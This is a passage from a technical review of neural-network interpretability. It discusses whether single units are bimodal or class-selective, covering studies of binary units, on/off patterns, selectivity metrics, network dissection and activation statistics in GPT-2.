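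### Units that fire for some whole classes and not others

Wu, Lin and Tang (2015), in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, made the units themselves almost binary. They replaced ReLU with

f(y) = min(max(ky + 0.5, 0), 1),

which is 0 for low inputs, 1 for high inputs and a straight line with slope k in between. Training adjusts k along with the weights, and an extra term in the training objective, −ln|k|, rewards steeper slopes. As k grows, the function approaches a step from 0 to 1. After training, the researchers replaced it with an actual step.

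The histogram of such a unit must have two spikes. As with a sigmoid, both can come from a single Gaussian peak, so the useful information is which inputs fall in each spike.

Wu and colleagues computed how often each of 4,096 units in a late layer fired for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They found units that fired for every image of some classes (positive classes) and for no images of others (negative classes). The remaining classes were ambiguous. A unit that responded only to noise would fire at about the same rate for every class. One unit separated animals from artificial objects, and another separated dogs from birds, fish and reptiles. Other units had equally clear positive and negative classes but no obvious meaning in terms of the labels.

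To find out what a unit responds to, Wu and colleagues removed parts of an image until the unit's binary state flipped, then looked at what remained. For one unit, the remaining parts resembled wings, in images of butterflies, geese, mushrooms, sailboats and mountains. This unit is more like the imaginary unit B, which is high for several classes, than a detector of one class. They do not report what share of the 4,096 units behaves this way.

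They also binarised the last hidden layer of ordinary ReLU networks for comparison. The results differ greatly between MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary ReLU network | Binarised | Binarised, output layer retrained | Binary units of Wu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.11% | 95.38% | 98.37% | 99.22% |
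| CIFAR-10 | 75.40% | 38.04% | 62.39% | 75.76% |
| ImageNet | 56.66% | 53.67% | 54.06% | 56.13% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network lost 13 percentage points even after its output layer was retrained, so the size of the activations mattered a lot. Not every ReLU network, then, loses as little as DeepID2+ did. Training units to be binary avoided nearly all of the loss, but the resulting firing rates are a poor guide to networks trained without that pressure.

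### On/off patterns in ordinary networks

In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* (2020), Davel, Theunissen and colleagues found a similar pattern without pushing the units to be binary. They trained fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, to classify either MNIST digits or the ten kinds of clothing in Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST). One set of experiments varied the number of hidden layers, with 100 units per layer, and another varied the width of networks with ten hidden layers. They did not use dropout or batch normalisation, two common additions that make training noisier.

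One experiment measured the share of each digit's images that activated each unit in a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units. In the first two layers, most units responded to some images from several classes. Deeper in the network, each unit responded to either virtually all of a class's images or none of them. Most of this change happened within a few layers.

To measure this for a whole layer, Davel and colleagues recorded which units were on and which were off for each image. With 100 units, this gives a string of 100 bits, called a pattern. Suppose a class has N images and the k-th pattern occurs for nₖ of them. The entropy of the patterns and the resulting perplexity are

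H = −Σₖ (nₖ/N) ln(nₖ/N), P = eᴴ.

Perplexity can be read as an effective number of patterns. It is 1 if all images in the class share one pattern and N if each of the N images has its own. Two equally common patterns give a perplexity of 2. If 900 out of 1,000 images share a pattern and the other 100 each have their own, the perplexity is about 2.2.

Davel and colleagues computed perplexity on about 1,000 test images per class and averaged it over the classes. In the first two layers of sufficiently wide networks, the average was close to 1,000, so nearly every image had its own pattern. It then dropped sharply and stayed very near 1 in the later layers. The drop was sharper in wider networks and more gradual for FMNIST, whose classes are harder to tell apart. Once a network was deep enough for its task, extra layers mostly passed on a pattern that was already the same throughout each class.

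A perplexity near 1 requires nearly all images in a class to produce the same on/off pattern. With 1,000 images in a class, a value of 1.1 would mean that about 99% share one pattern, if the rest each have their own. Every unit in the layer would then have a firing rate of at least 99% or at most 1% for that class. But low perplexity alone does not show that the units distinguish between classes. If every unit were always on, the perplexity would be 1 for every class, and the on/off states would carry no information.

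### Classifying from on/off states alone

Davel and colleagues addressed this by building classifiers from the units of a single layer. They started with three ways to estimate how likely a unit's pre-activation z is for each class:

- The discrete estimate uses only whether z is positive. If it is, the estimate is the unit's firing rate for the class on the training images. Otherwise it is 1 minus that rate.
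- The continuous estimate uses the value of z and a smoothed histogram of the unit's pre-activations for the class.
- The combined estimate uses the discrete method when z is negative and the continuous method otherwise.

For each class, they multiplied the estimates over all the units in the layer, treating the units as independent, and weighted the product by how common the class is. The classifier then chose the most probable class.

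In an FMNIST network with six hidden layers, all three classifiers had almost the same accuracy in the later layers, where they matched or slightly exceeded the network itself. In the first layer, the combined classifier did better than the other two. The on/off states are therefore nearly sufficient for classification in deeper layers, at least when the layers are wide enough. In narrow layers, the discrete classifier often did much worse. Accuracy in later layers also rose during training, while accuracy in early layers changed less.

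Davel and colleagues repeated the test with sigmoid units, counting a unit as on when its activation exceeded 0.5. The discrete classifier again worked well, although the continuous one was slightly better in deeper layers. So the result does not depend on ReLU's exact zeros. Batch normalisation, noise in the training data and some other optimisers generally raised perplexity and made units less consistently on or off. These effects matter when comparing the results with modern image classifiers.

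High accuracy from on/off states is weaker evidence of two peaks than the firing rates are. For example, a network might have 100 units with independent noise and two equally common classes. In every unit, the pre-activations for each class are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the class means are −σ and +σ. Each unit is on for 84% of one class and 16% of the other, so a classifier that combines all 100 on/off states would make practically no errors. But every unit's pre-activations have a single peak, because the means are only 2σ apart.

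In a follow-up study, *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, Mouton and Davel (2022) trained similar networks until they classified all 55,000 training images correctly, then counted the distinct on/off patterns in each layer. In the MNIST networks with 100 units per layer, no two images from different classes shared a pattern.

They also trained a decision tree on each layer's patterns. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and here each question is whether a particular unit is on. The table gives averages over three MNIST networks, each with ten hidden layers of 100 units.

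| Hidden layer | Distinct patterns in 55,000 images | Questions in the tree | Tree's accuracy on test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 6 | 342 | 10 | 97.84% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

All of these trees classified the training images perfectly, but in the first layer they needed thousands of questions because almost every image had its own pattern. From the seventh layer on, they needed only nine, the minimum for distinguishing ten classes, since each question adds only one possible outcome.

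The tree for the last hidden layer included units that fit each of the two rival interpretations. One unit was on only for zeros, so it is a good candidate for a class detector. Several others were on for more than one digit and were useful only in combination. A layer can therefore contain many general-purpose features even when nearly all of its units are all-or-none.

Mouton and Davel also found that in narrower networks, images from different classes sometimes shared an on/off pattern. In the fifth layer of a network with 20 units per layer, four oddly written fives had the same pattern as 3,221 threes. At that depth, the on/off states seem to reflect an image's appearance more than its label. The images that put a unit above zero and those that put it below may nearly match the classes without being defined by them.

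### An image classifier without all-or-none firing rates

Results from small fully connected networks might not carry over to the convolutional networks that researchers use for photographs. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations*, provide a comparison. They introduced an activation function that approximates a step,

f(x) = σ(α₁ tanh(α₀x)),

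where σ is the sigmoid and α₀ and α₁ control the steepness. They used it in the last layer before the classifier of a WideResNet, a convolutional network, and replaced it with an exact step after training.

For each unit in that layer, they computed the share of deer images in CIFAR-10 that turned it on. The shares were concentrated near 0 and 1, in about equal numbers. An ordinary WideResNet showed no such concentration, and results for the other nine classes were similar. Ordinary training therefore does not always produce the pattern Davel and colleagues saw.

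The comparison depends on how Park and colleagues binarised the ordinary network. They set each unit's threshold so that the unit was on for the same share of inputs as in the network trained with the new function. That share was probably around half for a typical unit, since the rates for each class in the network trained with the new function split about evenly between 0 and 1. Such a threshold can hide a class detector. If the imaginary unit A, which is high for one class in ten, had to be on for half of all inputs, it would be on for all of that class and about 44% of every other class. Most of its firing rates would then be far from both 0 and 1, although a higher threshold would separate its class from the others almost perfectly.

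In the same paper, Park and colleagues split each ordinary unit's activations at the median and used only the image's true class to predict whether the unit was on. They were right 88.4% of the time on average. With ten equally common classes, the best possible score is 50% for unit D, which ignores class, 60% for unit A, almost 100% for unit B, and 92% for unit C, whose class means are evenly spaced. The ordinary WideResNet's units therefore seem to depend strongly on class, but a unit can exceed their average score with only one peak, as C does.

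Cutting activations at the median reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 95.6% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.2% to 70.7% on CIFAR-100. The network with the new activation function lost no accuracy when Park and colleagues replaced that function with an exact step. The ordinary network may have lost accuracy partly because the thresholds were badly placed and partly because the cut discarded information in the size of the activations.

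Park and colleagues also plotted one histogram of the ordinary network's ReLU outputs on CIFAR-100 and found no concentration at two values. This does not rule out bimodal units, because the histogram pools all the units in the layer. If each unit had two clear peaks but the upper peak fell at a different activation value in each unit, pooling would blur the upper peaks together.

The findings of Davel and colleagues and of Park and colleagues are compatible. Davel and colleagues used fully connected networks with spare layers, an easier task and no batch normalisation, which WideResNets normally use. They also divided the inputs at zero, where ReLU switches from off to on, rather than at a threshold taken from another network.

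### Why an all-or-none firing rate does not prove a dip

Histograms and class firing rates can show that a unit's activation depends on class and which classes lie on each side of a threshold. Selectivity indices can then measure how much more strongly the unit responds to one class than to the others. But firing rates alone cannot show that a unit's activation density has two peaks, because they do not record how far the values lie from the threshold.

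A unit's firing rates can separate two classes perfectly even when its pre-activations are not bimodal. Suppose the pre-activations follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with all the positive values coming from one class and all the negative values from another. The unit's firing rate is 100% for the first class and 0% for the second, but the density is highest at the threshold, where a bimodal unit would have a dip.

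Unit C, with its single flat-topped peak, is a less artificial case. If the threshold is in the middle of its ten class means, at 4.5σ, the firing rates are:

| Classes, in order of their means | Firing rate |
| --- | --- |
| First three | below 1% |
| Fourth | 7% |
| Fifth | 31% |
| Sixth | 69% |
| Seventh | 93% |
| Last three | above 99% |

This unit has three positive classes, three negative classes and four ambiguous ones. Wu and colleagues describe the same kind of arrangement in their binary units, so those firing rates could come from single-peaked pre-activations.

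The inference is safer when every class is all-or-none, as in the deep layers that Davel and colleagues studied. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a unit's values within each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation σ. If the unit fires for at least 99% of the examples in some classes and at most 1% in each of the others, every class mean is at least 2.33σ from the threshold, so the density at the threshold is at most 0.027/σ. Each side of the threshold has at least one class mean, where the density is at least 0.040/σ from that class alone. The density is therefore lower at the threshold than at some point on each side, so it has at least two peaks.

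By this argument, most units in those deep layers probably have bimodal pre-activations, and the share could be close to 100%. The argument is weakest in its assumption about the shape of each class's distribution. Davel and colleagues show class histograms for only one example unit, in the first hidden layer, where firing is not all-or-none. A dip test on the pre-activations of the deep layers would check the conclusion directly.

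The argument also fails when there are many classes, because a rarer group needs a wider gap to form its own peak. A unit that fires for 99% of the images in one ImageNet class and 1% of those in each of the other 999 could have a gap of only 4.65σ between the two groups, just short of the 4.68σ needed for a second peak when the smaller group makes up one in 1,000 images.

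## Do the units detect classes? Evidence from labels

To test whether a unit detects a class, researchers compare the unit's activations on members of that class with its activations on everything else. The several ways of making this comparison can give such different results that researchers studying the same network have reached opposite conclusions about whether it contains detectors.

### Measures of class selectivity

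Let A be the class of interest. The main measures are:

- Localist selectivity, a yes-or-no criterion. A unit passes if its lowest activation for a member of A is higher than its highest activation for any other input, so the two groups do not overlap at all.
- Precision among the top activations. Take the inputs with the highest activations, usually 60 or 100 of them, and compute the share that belongs to A.
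- Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), which is (μ_A − μ_other)/(μ_A + μ_other), where μ_A is the mean activation for A and μ_other the mean for all other inputs. It is 0 if the means are equal and 1 if only members of A activate the unit. It makes sense only for activations that are never negative.
- Hit rate and false-alarm rate. For a threshold t, the hit rate H is the share of A's members above t, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of non-members above t. The largest value of H − F over all thresholds is the maximum informedness. It equals twice the best balanced accuracy minus 1.
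- AUROC, the area under the curve that plots H against F as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random member of A has a higher activation than a random non-member. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

The table shows these measures for the four imaginary units, using the class with the highest mean for each unit. It also includes a version of unit A whose favoured class is at 3σ instead of 6σ.

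| Unit | Two peaks before ReLU | Precision in the top 1% | CCMAS after ReLU | Maximum informedness | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (one class at 6σ) | yes | 100% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A with its class at 3σ | no | 100% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| B (five classes at 6σ) | yes | 20% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| C (ten evenly spaced classes) | no | 90% | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| D (noise) | no | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

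B has the deepest dip between its peaks but looks like a poor detector on every measure. C has one flat-topped peak and scores well on everything except CCMAS. So searching a layer for selective units would pick out different units than searching it for bimodal ones.

The table omits localist selectivity because it depends on the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, unit A meets the criterion more often than not. With 50,000, it almost never does, because a few of the 45,000 non-members will produce higher activations than the lowest members.

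### A butterfly unit that misses most butterflies

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, by Ella Gale and colleagues, describes a unit in the first fully connected layer of AlexNet that has very high scores on two of these measures. The researchers recorded its activations on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, including 1,241 of monarch butterflies.

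Of the 60 images that activate the unit most, 59 show monarchs, a precision of 98%. The unit's CCMAS is 0.92 and its mean activation for monarchs is 39.2, which together imply a mean of about 1.6 for all other images. But a threshold that admits only the top 60 images detects 59 of the 1,241 monarchs, a hit rate of 5%. The unit's activation is exactly zero for 72 monarchs. Neither precision nor CCMAS reflects these misses, because precision is calculated from only the top 60 images and CCMAS compares only averages.

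Lowering the threshold catches far more monarchs but also far more other images. At the threshold with the maximum informedness, 0.82, over 99% of the images above it are not monarchs, according to the paper. The paper calls this percentage the false-alarm rate, but it defines that rate as the share of non-monarchs that fall above the threshold, which cannot exceed about 12% when informedness is 0.82. Monarchs are so rare that they would still be greatly outnumbered, since 12% of the other images would be more than 86,000 photographs. If half the images in a sample showed monarchs, about nine-tenths of those above the same threshold would be monarchs.

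The unit's activation is zero for more than 80% of images, and its positive values fall off roughly exponentially. Its histogram therefore has a spike at zero and a tail, with most of the monarchs in the tail. A test for two peaks would probably not flag this unit, even though it responds much more to monarchs than to most other images.

Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, reports a more extreme case from a network trained on handwritten digits. One unit was active for a single image out of thousands. Its CCMAS and precision were both 1.0, because no image from any other class activated it, but its maximum informedness was below 0.01. Martin recommends informedness as the most reliable of the measures he compared.

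### When small networks learn local codes

Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, surveyed networks small enough to check on every input. They counted units that pass the localist criterion, which they call local codes. They also included units whose activations for one class are all lower than for the others, and required a gap of at least 0.05 between the activations for the one class and those for the rest.

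The networks had 500 inputs and one hidden layer, usually of sigmoid units. The standard dataset contained 500 strings of 500 bits, divided into ten classes. All members of a class had ones in the same block of 50 positions, and a third of their remaining bits were ones, placed at random. A hidden unit could recognise a class by adding up the bits in that class's block. In the standard version, the network had to output a 50-bit code for the class, and each code contained 25 ones. All networks learned the task perfectly.

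Local codes usually made up 0–10% of the hidden layer. They are very unlikely to be accidents, since the probability that 50 chosen strings out of 500 have the 50 highest activations by chance is below 1 in 10⁶⁹. The researchers then changed one factor at a time.

| Change | Effect on the number of local codes |
| --- | --- |
| More hidden units | Rises up to about 1,000 hidden units, then falls |
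| Fewer training examples | More |
| Fewer ones among the random bits | More |
| ReLU instead of sigmoid | Slightly more |
| One output unit per class instead of the 50-bit code | Far fewer |
| Random deletions from each class's shared block | Fewer, and none when about 40% of the block is missing |

Gale and colleagues also varied dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of the hidden units at each step. The average number of local codes was 18 without dropout, 16 with 20% dropout, 21 with 50%, 35 with 70% and 74 with 90%. The 74 codes at 90% dropout average about seven for each of the ten classes. Gale and colleagues suggest that copies of a local code protect against noise, because the information survives if at least one copy stays on.

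These results give two reasons to expect few local codes in an image classifier. Photographs of the same class do not share a fixed block of pixels, although later layers may compute something equivalent. Image classifiers also usually have one output unit per class, which greatly reduced the number of local codes in the survey. The researchers therefore expected local codes in the middle and higher layers of deep networks but not in the last hidden layer.

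A dip test could easily have missed these local codes. Each class was a tenth of the data, and the test needs about 1,400 inputs to detect a group of that size that lies 6σ from the rest. The standard dataset had only 500.

### AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet

*Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) applied several selectivity measures to 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. None of the units met the localist criterion. A more lenient version measures the share of a class's images that activate a unit more than every image outside the class, and this share averaged less than 0.25% in each layer. Precision and CCMAS suggested higher selectivity.

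| Layer | Units | Mean precision in the top 100 | Mean CCMAS, best class | Mean CCMAS, second-best class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last convolutional | 233 | 9.6% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| First fully connected | 2,738 | 12.1% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Second fully connected | 2,239 | 15.4% | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Several classes can have a high CCMAS for the same unit, so a high score does not establish a strong preference for one class. A CCMAS of 0.85 means that the favoured class has about 12 times the mean activation of the other images, but the second-best class has nearly the same score. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, while the most common class among its top 100 images was orangutans, with 14 images. When a unit is at zero for most images, a few strong activations are enough to give a class a high CCMAS.

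The 2020 paper found that the measures agree only weakly across units. The correlation between precision and CCMAS was 0.38, and maximum informedness had a correlation of about 0.15 with either. Two-thirds of the units in the second fully connected layer had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. At best, 8% of the images in a class had higher activations than every image outside it. The unit with the highest maximum informedness, 0.91, was another monarch unit, and most of the images above its best threshold were again not of monarchs.

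The researchers then examined units in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, that earlier work had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100 images from each ImageNet class, which gave 300 images from three bus classes and 99,700 other images. The table shows the unit in each network that scored highest for buses in the earlier work.

| Network and training data | Buses that activate the unit | Other images that activate it | Mean activation, buses and others | Buses in the top 100 |
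| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, scenes | 99% | 64% | 132 and 16 | 45 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 100% | 91% | 41 and 12 | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, objects | 99% | 82% | 73 and 23 | 0 |

Any activation above zero counts as a detection here, which makes the false alarms look worse than they would at a well-chosen threshold. The top 100 images are more informative. For the VGG-16 unit, 45 of them show buses, while a random sample of 100 would contain 0.3 on average. The unit is therefore strongly related to buses, but an image that activates it strongly is still slightly more likely to show something else. The GoogLeNet unit in the last row responds more to buses on average, but its strongest activations are all for other classes.

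The paper contrasts these units with ones in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward. In small recurrent networks trained to recall lists of words, Bowers and colleagues had found units that passed the localist criterion for a letter. One unit had a higher activation for every word containing "j" than for any word without it. They argued that a network holding several words in memory at once needs selective units to keep the words from blending together. Image classifiers handle one image at a time, so they don't have this need.

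This explanation now looks doubtful. The 2018 survey found local codes in networks that never held two items at once. Martin repeated the recurrent experiment but checked the units at every position in the list, not only with one-word lists. Few of the most selective units preferred the same letter or word at every position, and longer lists did not increase selectivity.

### Object detectors without object labels

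The strongest evidence for detectors comes from a method that compares units with labelled regions inside images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, apply it to convolutional units as follows:

1. Set a threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images.
2. In each image, mark the region M where the unit exceeds the threshold.
3. For each of about 1,200 concepts, such as "lamp", "wheel" or "striped", compare M with the region L that carries that label. The score is the intersection over union, IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, with both areas summed over the dataset.
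4. Label the unit with its best concept, and call it a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

The cutoff of 0.04 is low. If the marked and labelled regions have the same total area, only about 8% of each has to overlap to reach it. Two unrelated regions, each covering 0.5% of the positions, would have an IoU of about 0.0025. A unit at the cutoff is therefore well above chance but far from outlining the object.

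The same study used a control similar to the random directions discussed earlier. The researchers rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer into random combinations of one another, which preserves all the information in the layer. This reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. Concepts therefore line up with individual units much more than with arbitrary directions, which is evidence that single units are meaningful, even if they detect concepts only loosely.

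In 2020, Bau and colleagues studied a VGG-16 network trained only to classify scenes. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane", and runway and hangar scenes do not always contain an airplane. Unit 150 still came to respond to airplanes, with an IoU of 0.09, although the network could not have copied this category from its labels.

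The unit's balanced accuracy of 85.6% on ImageNet airplanes corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, lower than the 0.82 and 0.91 of the two monarch units that the AlexNet study rejected as detectors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the airplane unit, because the monarch scores come from AlexNet's training images and include only those it classified correctly. But the two groups of researchers clearly disagree more about what to call such units than about the measurements. If the airplane unit misses airplanes at the same rate as it falsely flags other images, only about 1 in 85 of the ImageNet images above its threshold shows an airplane.

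Bau and colleagues also removed units by setting their output to zero, without retraining the network. For each scene class, they ranked the 512 units by how much the removal of each one reduced accuracy at telling that class from the rest. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effects on held-out ones. The results for ski resorts were:

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
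| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Results were similar for other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. The network thus depends on a small set of units for each class.

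However, these units do not detect the class itself. The four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which all occur in many other scenes. The units that best matched a concept also tended to be important for many scene classes. Unit 150, which a person could call an airplane detector, helps the network identify several scene classes.

The study also found similar units in networks that learn to generate realistic pictures without labels of any kind. Removing the 20 units most closely related to trees from one such network reduced the area of trees in its pictures by 53%, while buildings stayed in place. Almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must also contribute to drawing trees.

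### What counts as a detector

Part of the dispute is about what "object detector" means. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* acknowledges this and suggests two possible standards. The strict one requires perfect separation. The looser one requires a threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The monarch units fail even the looser standard on ImageNet's natural mix of classes, but they would pass it easily on a sample with equal numbers of monarchs and other images. To settle the dispute, researchers would therefore need to agree on the mix of inputs as well as the standard.

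Martin shows how much the choice of standard matters by applying three standards to the same units. The units come from small networks trained on Iris (measurements of 150 flowers from three species), MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. His version of precision uses a unit's top n activations, where n is the number of class members, or only the non-zero activations if there are fewer than n.

| Dataset | Units | Precision above 75% | One class fully separate | Separate by more than half the unit's range |
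| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris | 4,194 | 97% | 67% | 2% |
| MNIST | 3,529 | 40% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,824 | 32% | 0.3% | 0% |

Researchers have used the first and third standards to define "object detectors" and "localist units". Two-fifths of the MNIST units count as detectors by the first standard and none by the third. Martin found no gap in the distribution of scores at any of these cutoffs, so the scores don't suggest that detectors are a separate kind of unit. He prefers to treat selectivity as a matter of degree.

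Other parts of the disagreement are factual. A person who wants to use the airplane unit as an alarm needs to know how many alarms will be false, which depends on how common airplanes are. No selectivity score can show whether the network itself uses the unit to recognise airplanes.

### One class, several classes, a part or a pattern

A unit with a high score for one class may respond to a broader category. Suppose a unit is on for every image of airliners and warplanes and off for ImageNet's other 998 classes. As a detector of airliners alone, it has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so its balanced accuracy and AUROC are both 99.95%. But half of the images that activate it show warplanes.

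In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) used this problem to test the measures themselves. For units with a known or well-matched concept, they randomly removed half of the concept's labels, which makes the description too narrow. In a second test, they doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes the description too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Of 18 measures, only five clearly passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and hit rate) and the area under the precision–recall curve. AUROC and balanced accuracy failed, mainly for rare concepts. When the class labels are treated as the truth and the unit as the classifier, as in this section, these two measures fail the first test, so a unit that detects several classes can score well as a detector of one.

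The area under the precision–recall curve is close to average precision, which *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses for language models. It ranks sentences by a unit's pre-activation, computes the precision at each sentence that expresses the concept, and averages these values. Unlike precision in the top 60, this score depends on the whole class.

Published examples include units that mark a group of classes, part of an object or a pattern in the scene:

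- In a network trained on genetic data from different cell types, *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) found that first-layer units were mostly specific to one cell type. Units in the next three layers often responded to several closely related types, such as a group of neural cells.
- Martin describes earlier work on a wheel unit in an image classifier. Removing it lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2%, but the drop was 41% for the Model T Ford, 31% for bicycles and 16% for unicycles. The unit marks a part that these classes share.
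- *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes a unit with strongly negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs, horses, trucks and deer. The paper's main interpretation is that it responds to woodland and to the absence of sky and water, though it also considers round, eye-like shapes.

Class labels alone are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities. The unit in the last example would look like a detector for a group of classes, because ships usually appear on water and aeroplanes in the sky. Telling a background unit from an object unit requires images of objects against unusual backgrounds, such as an aeroplane in a hangar, or labels for individual image regions, as in network dissection.

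A unit can also mark several classes at different activation levels. Martin shows a unit in a recurrent network whose activations were highest for words with the letter "l", between 0.35 and 0.5 for words beginning with "d", and below 0.15 for words beginning with "b". A selectivity score for "l" is accurate but leaves out the distinct ranges for "d" and "b" words.

Most of these networks are small by current standards. Dravid and colleagues studied vision models with up to 5 billion parameters and counted the units that recur across independently trained models. Such units tend to be more selective than others. Their number grew roughly as the total number of units to the power 0.5 to 0.7, so in a network with 15 times as many units, their share is between a quarter and a half of what it was. Larger networks may thus contain more clear single-concept units in total, but as a smaller share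 of all units.

### How units that mark half the classes can identify every class

A network can recognise classes without having a separate detector for each one. The table shows four units like B, each on for five of the ten classes.

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 1 | off | on | off | on | off | on | off | on | on | off |
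| Unit 2 | off | on | off | on | off | on | on | off | off | on |
| Unit 3 | off | on | off | on | on | off | off | on | off | on |
| Unit 4 | off | on | on | off | off | on | off | on | off | on |

Suppose units 1, 2 and 3 are on and unit 4 is off. Unit 1 narrows the class down to 2, 4, 6, 8 or 9. Unit 2 leaves 2, 4 and 6, and unit 3 leaves 2 and 4. Because unit 4 is off, only class 4 remains. Every class has its own pattern, so the four units together identify it. Three units would not be enough, because they have only eight on/off patterns.

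The next layer can identify the class from this code using weighted sums. Suppose "on" counts as +1 and "off" as −1, and each class has an output unit whose weights are that class's own pattern. The output for the correct class is then 4. Each mismatch lowers the sum by 2, so every other class scores at most 2, and the correct class has the highest output.

With only four units, a single error can change the answer. If each unit is right 99.87% of the time, as B is with a threshold halfway between its groups, all four are right for 99.5% of inputs. If each is right only 85.6% of the time, like the airplane unit, this falls to 54%. More units can make up for these errors. With 50 units of this accuracy, each on for a random half of the classes, two classes differ on about 28 units on average. If the units' errors are independent, choosing the class whose pattern is closest to the observed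 one is right more than 99.9% of the time.

A layer like this could classify almost perfectly without any class detectors, even if every unit had two clear peaks. The 50-bit output code in the 2018 survey works the same way, since each class switches on 25 of the 50 output units. The networks with this output code also had the most local codes in their hidden layer, so one layer can identify classes through shared groups of units while the layer before it contains units for single classes.

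## Activation distributions in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Almost all current models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and update it layer by layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Most research on single units concerns the feed-forward layers, where each unit has one activation per token.

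Unlike an image classifier, a language model has no fixed list of classes. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 possible next tokens, but its units may respond to a language, a topic, a part of speech, the previous word or the position in the text. These categories overlap, since the same token can be French, a noun and part of a legal document. A researcher also has to think of a category before measuring whether a unit detects it.

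Most categories are rare, so even a unit that detected one perfectly would have only a tiny second peak, which the dip test can easily miss. Neighbouring tokens usually share a language and a topic, so treating them as independent samples makes p-values too small, as it does with neighbouring positions in an image.

A unit can also look more specific than it is when some of the inputs that activate it are rare. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe a unit that distinguished the titles of scientific papers from randomly chosen other tokens with an F1-score above 0.95. When they counted all its activations, fewer than half came from titles. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the random tokens to be visible in the histogram.

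### Skewness and kurtosis in place of a test

Studies of language models often summarise a unit by its skewness and kurtosis, which are used to calculate the bimodality coefficient, instead of testing for two peaks. Researchers can calculate both from running sums without storing the activations, which would take up about 39 terabytes for a model with 98,304 units and a dataset of 100 million tokens.

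Skewness averages the third power of each value's difference from the mean, and kurtosis averages the fourth, so both give extreme values a lot of weight. A unit whose activation is usually low and occasionally very high has positive skewness and a kurtosis well above the Gaussian's 3. The table shows that both statistics are poor indicators of the number of peaks.

| Distribution | Peaks | Skewness | Kurtosis |
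| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | one | 0 | 3 |
| Exponential | one | 2 | 9 |
| Unit B (half the inputs at 6σ) | two | 0 | 1.4 |
| Unit A (one input in 10 at 6σ) | two | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| One token in 100 at 6σ | two | 1.3 | 9.6 |
| One token in 10,000 at 6σ | two | 0.02 | 3.1 |
| A sixth of tokens at −6σ, a sixth at 6σ, the rest at 0 | three | 0 | 3 |

A clean detector that fires on one token in 100 has about the same kurtosis as the exponential distribution, whose density only decreases. A detector that fires on one token in 10,000 is almost indistinguishable from a Gaussian. The distribution in the last row matches a Gaussian exactly on both measures, even though it has three widely separated peaks.

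The two numbers do help exclude units like B. Two equal Gaussian groups with the same spread have a kurtosis below 2.5 whenever they are far enough apart to form two peaks. A unit with a kurtosis near 3 therefore does not split its inputs into two such groups.

### Units that recur across GPT-2 models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used these summaries to compare units that recur in separately trained models with units that do not. They studied five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting weights, and called a unit universal if it passed the following test:

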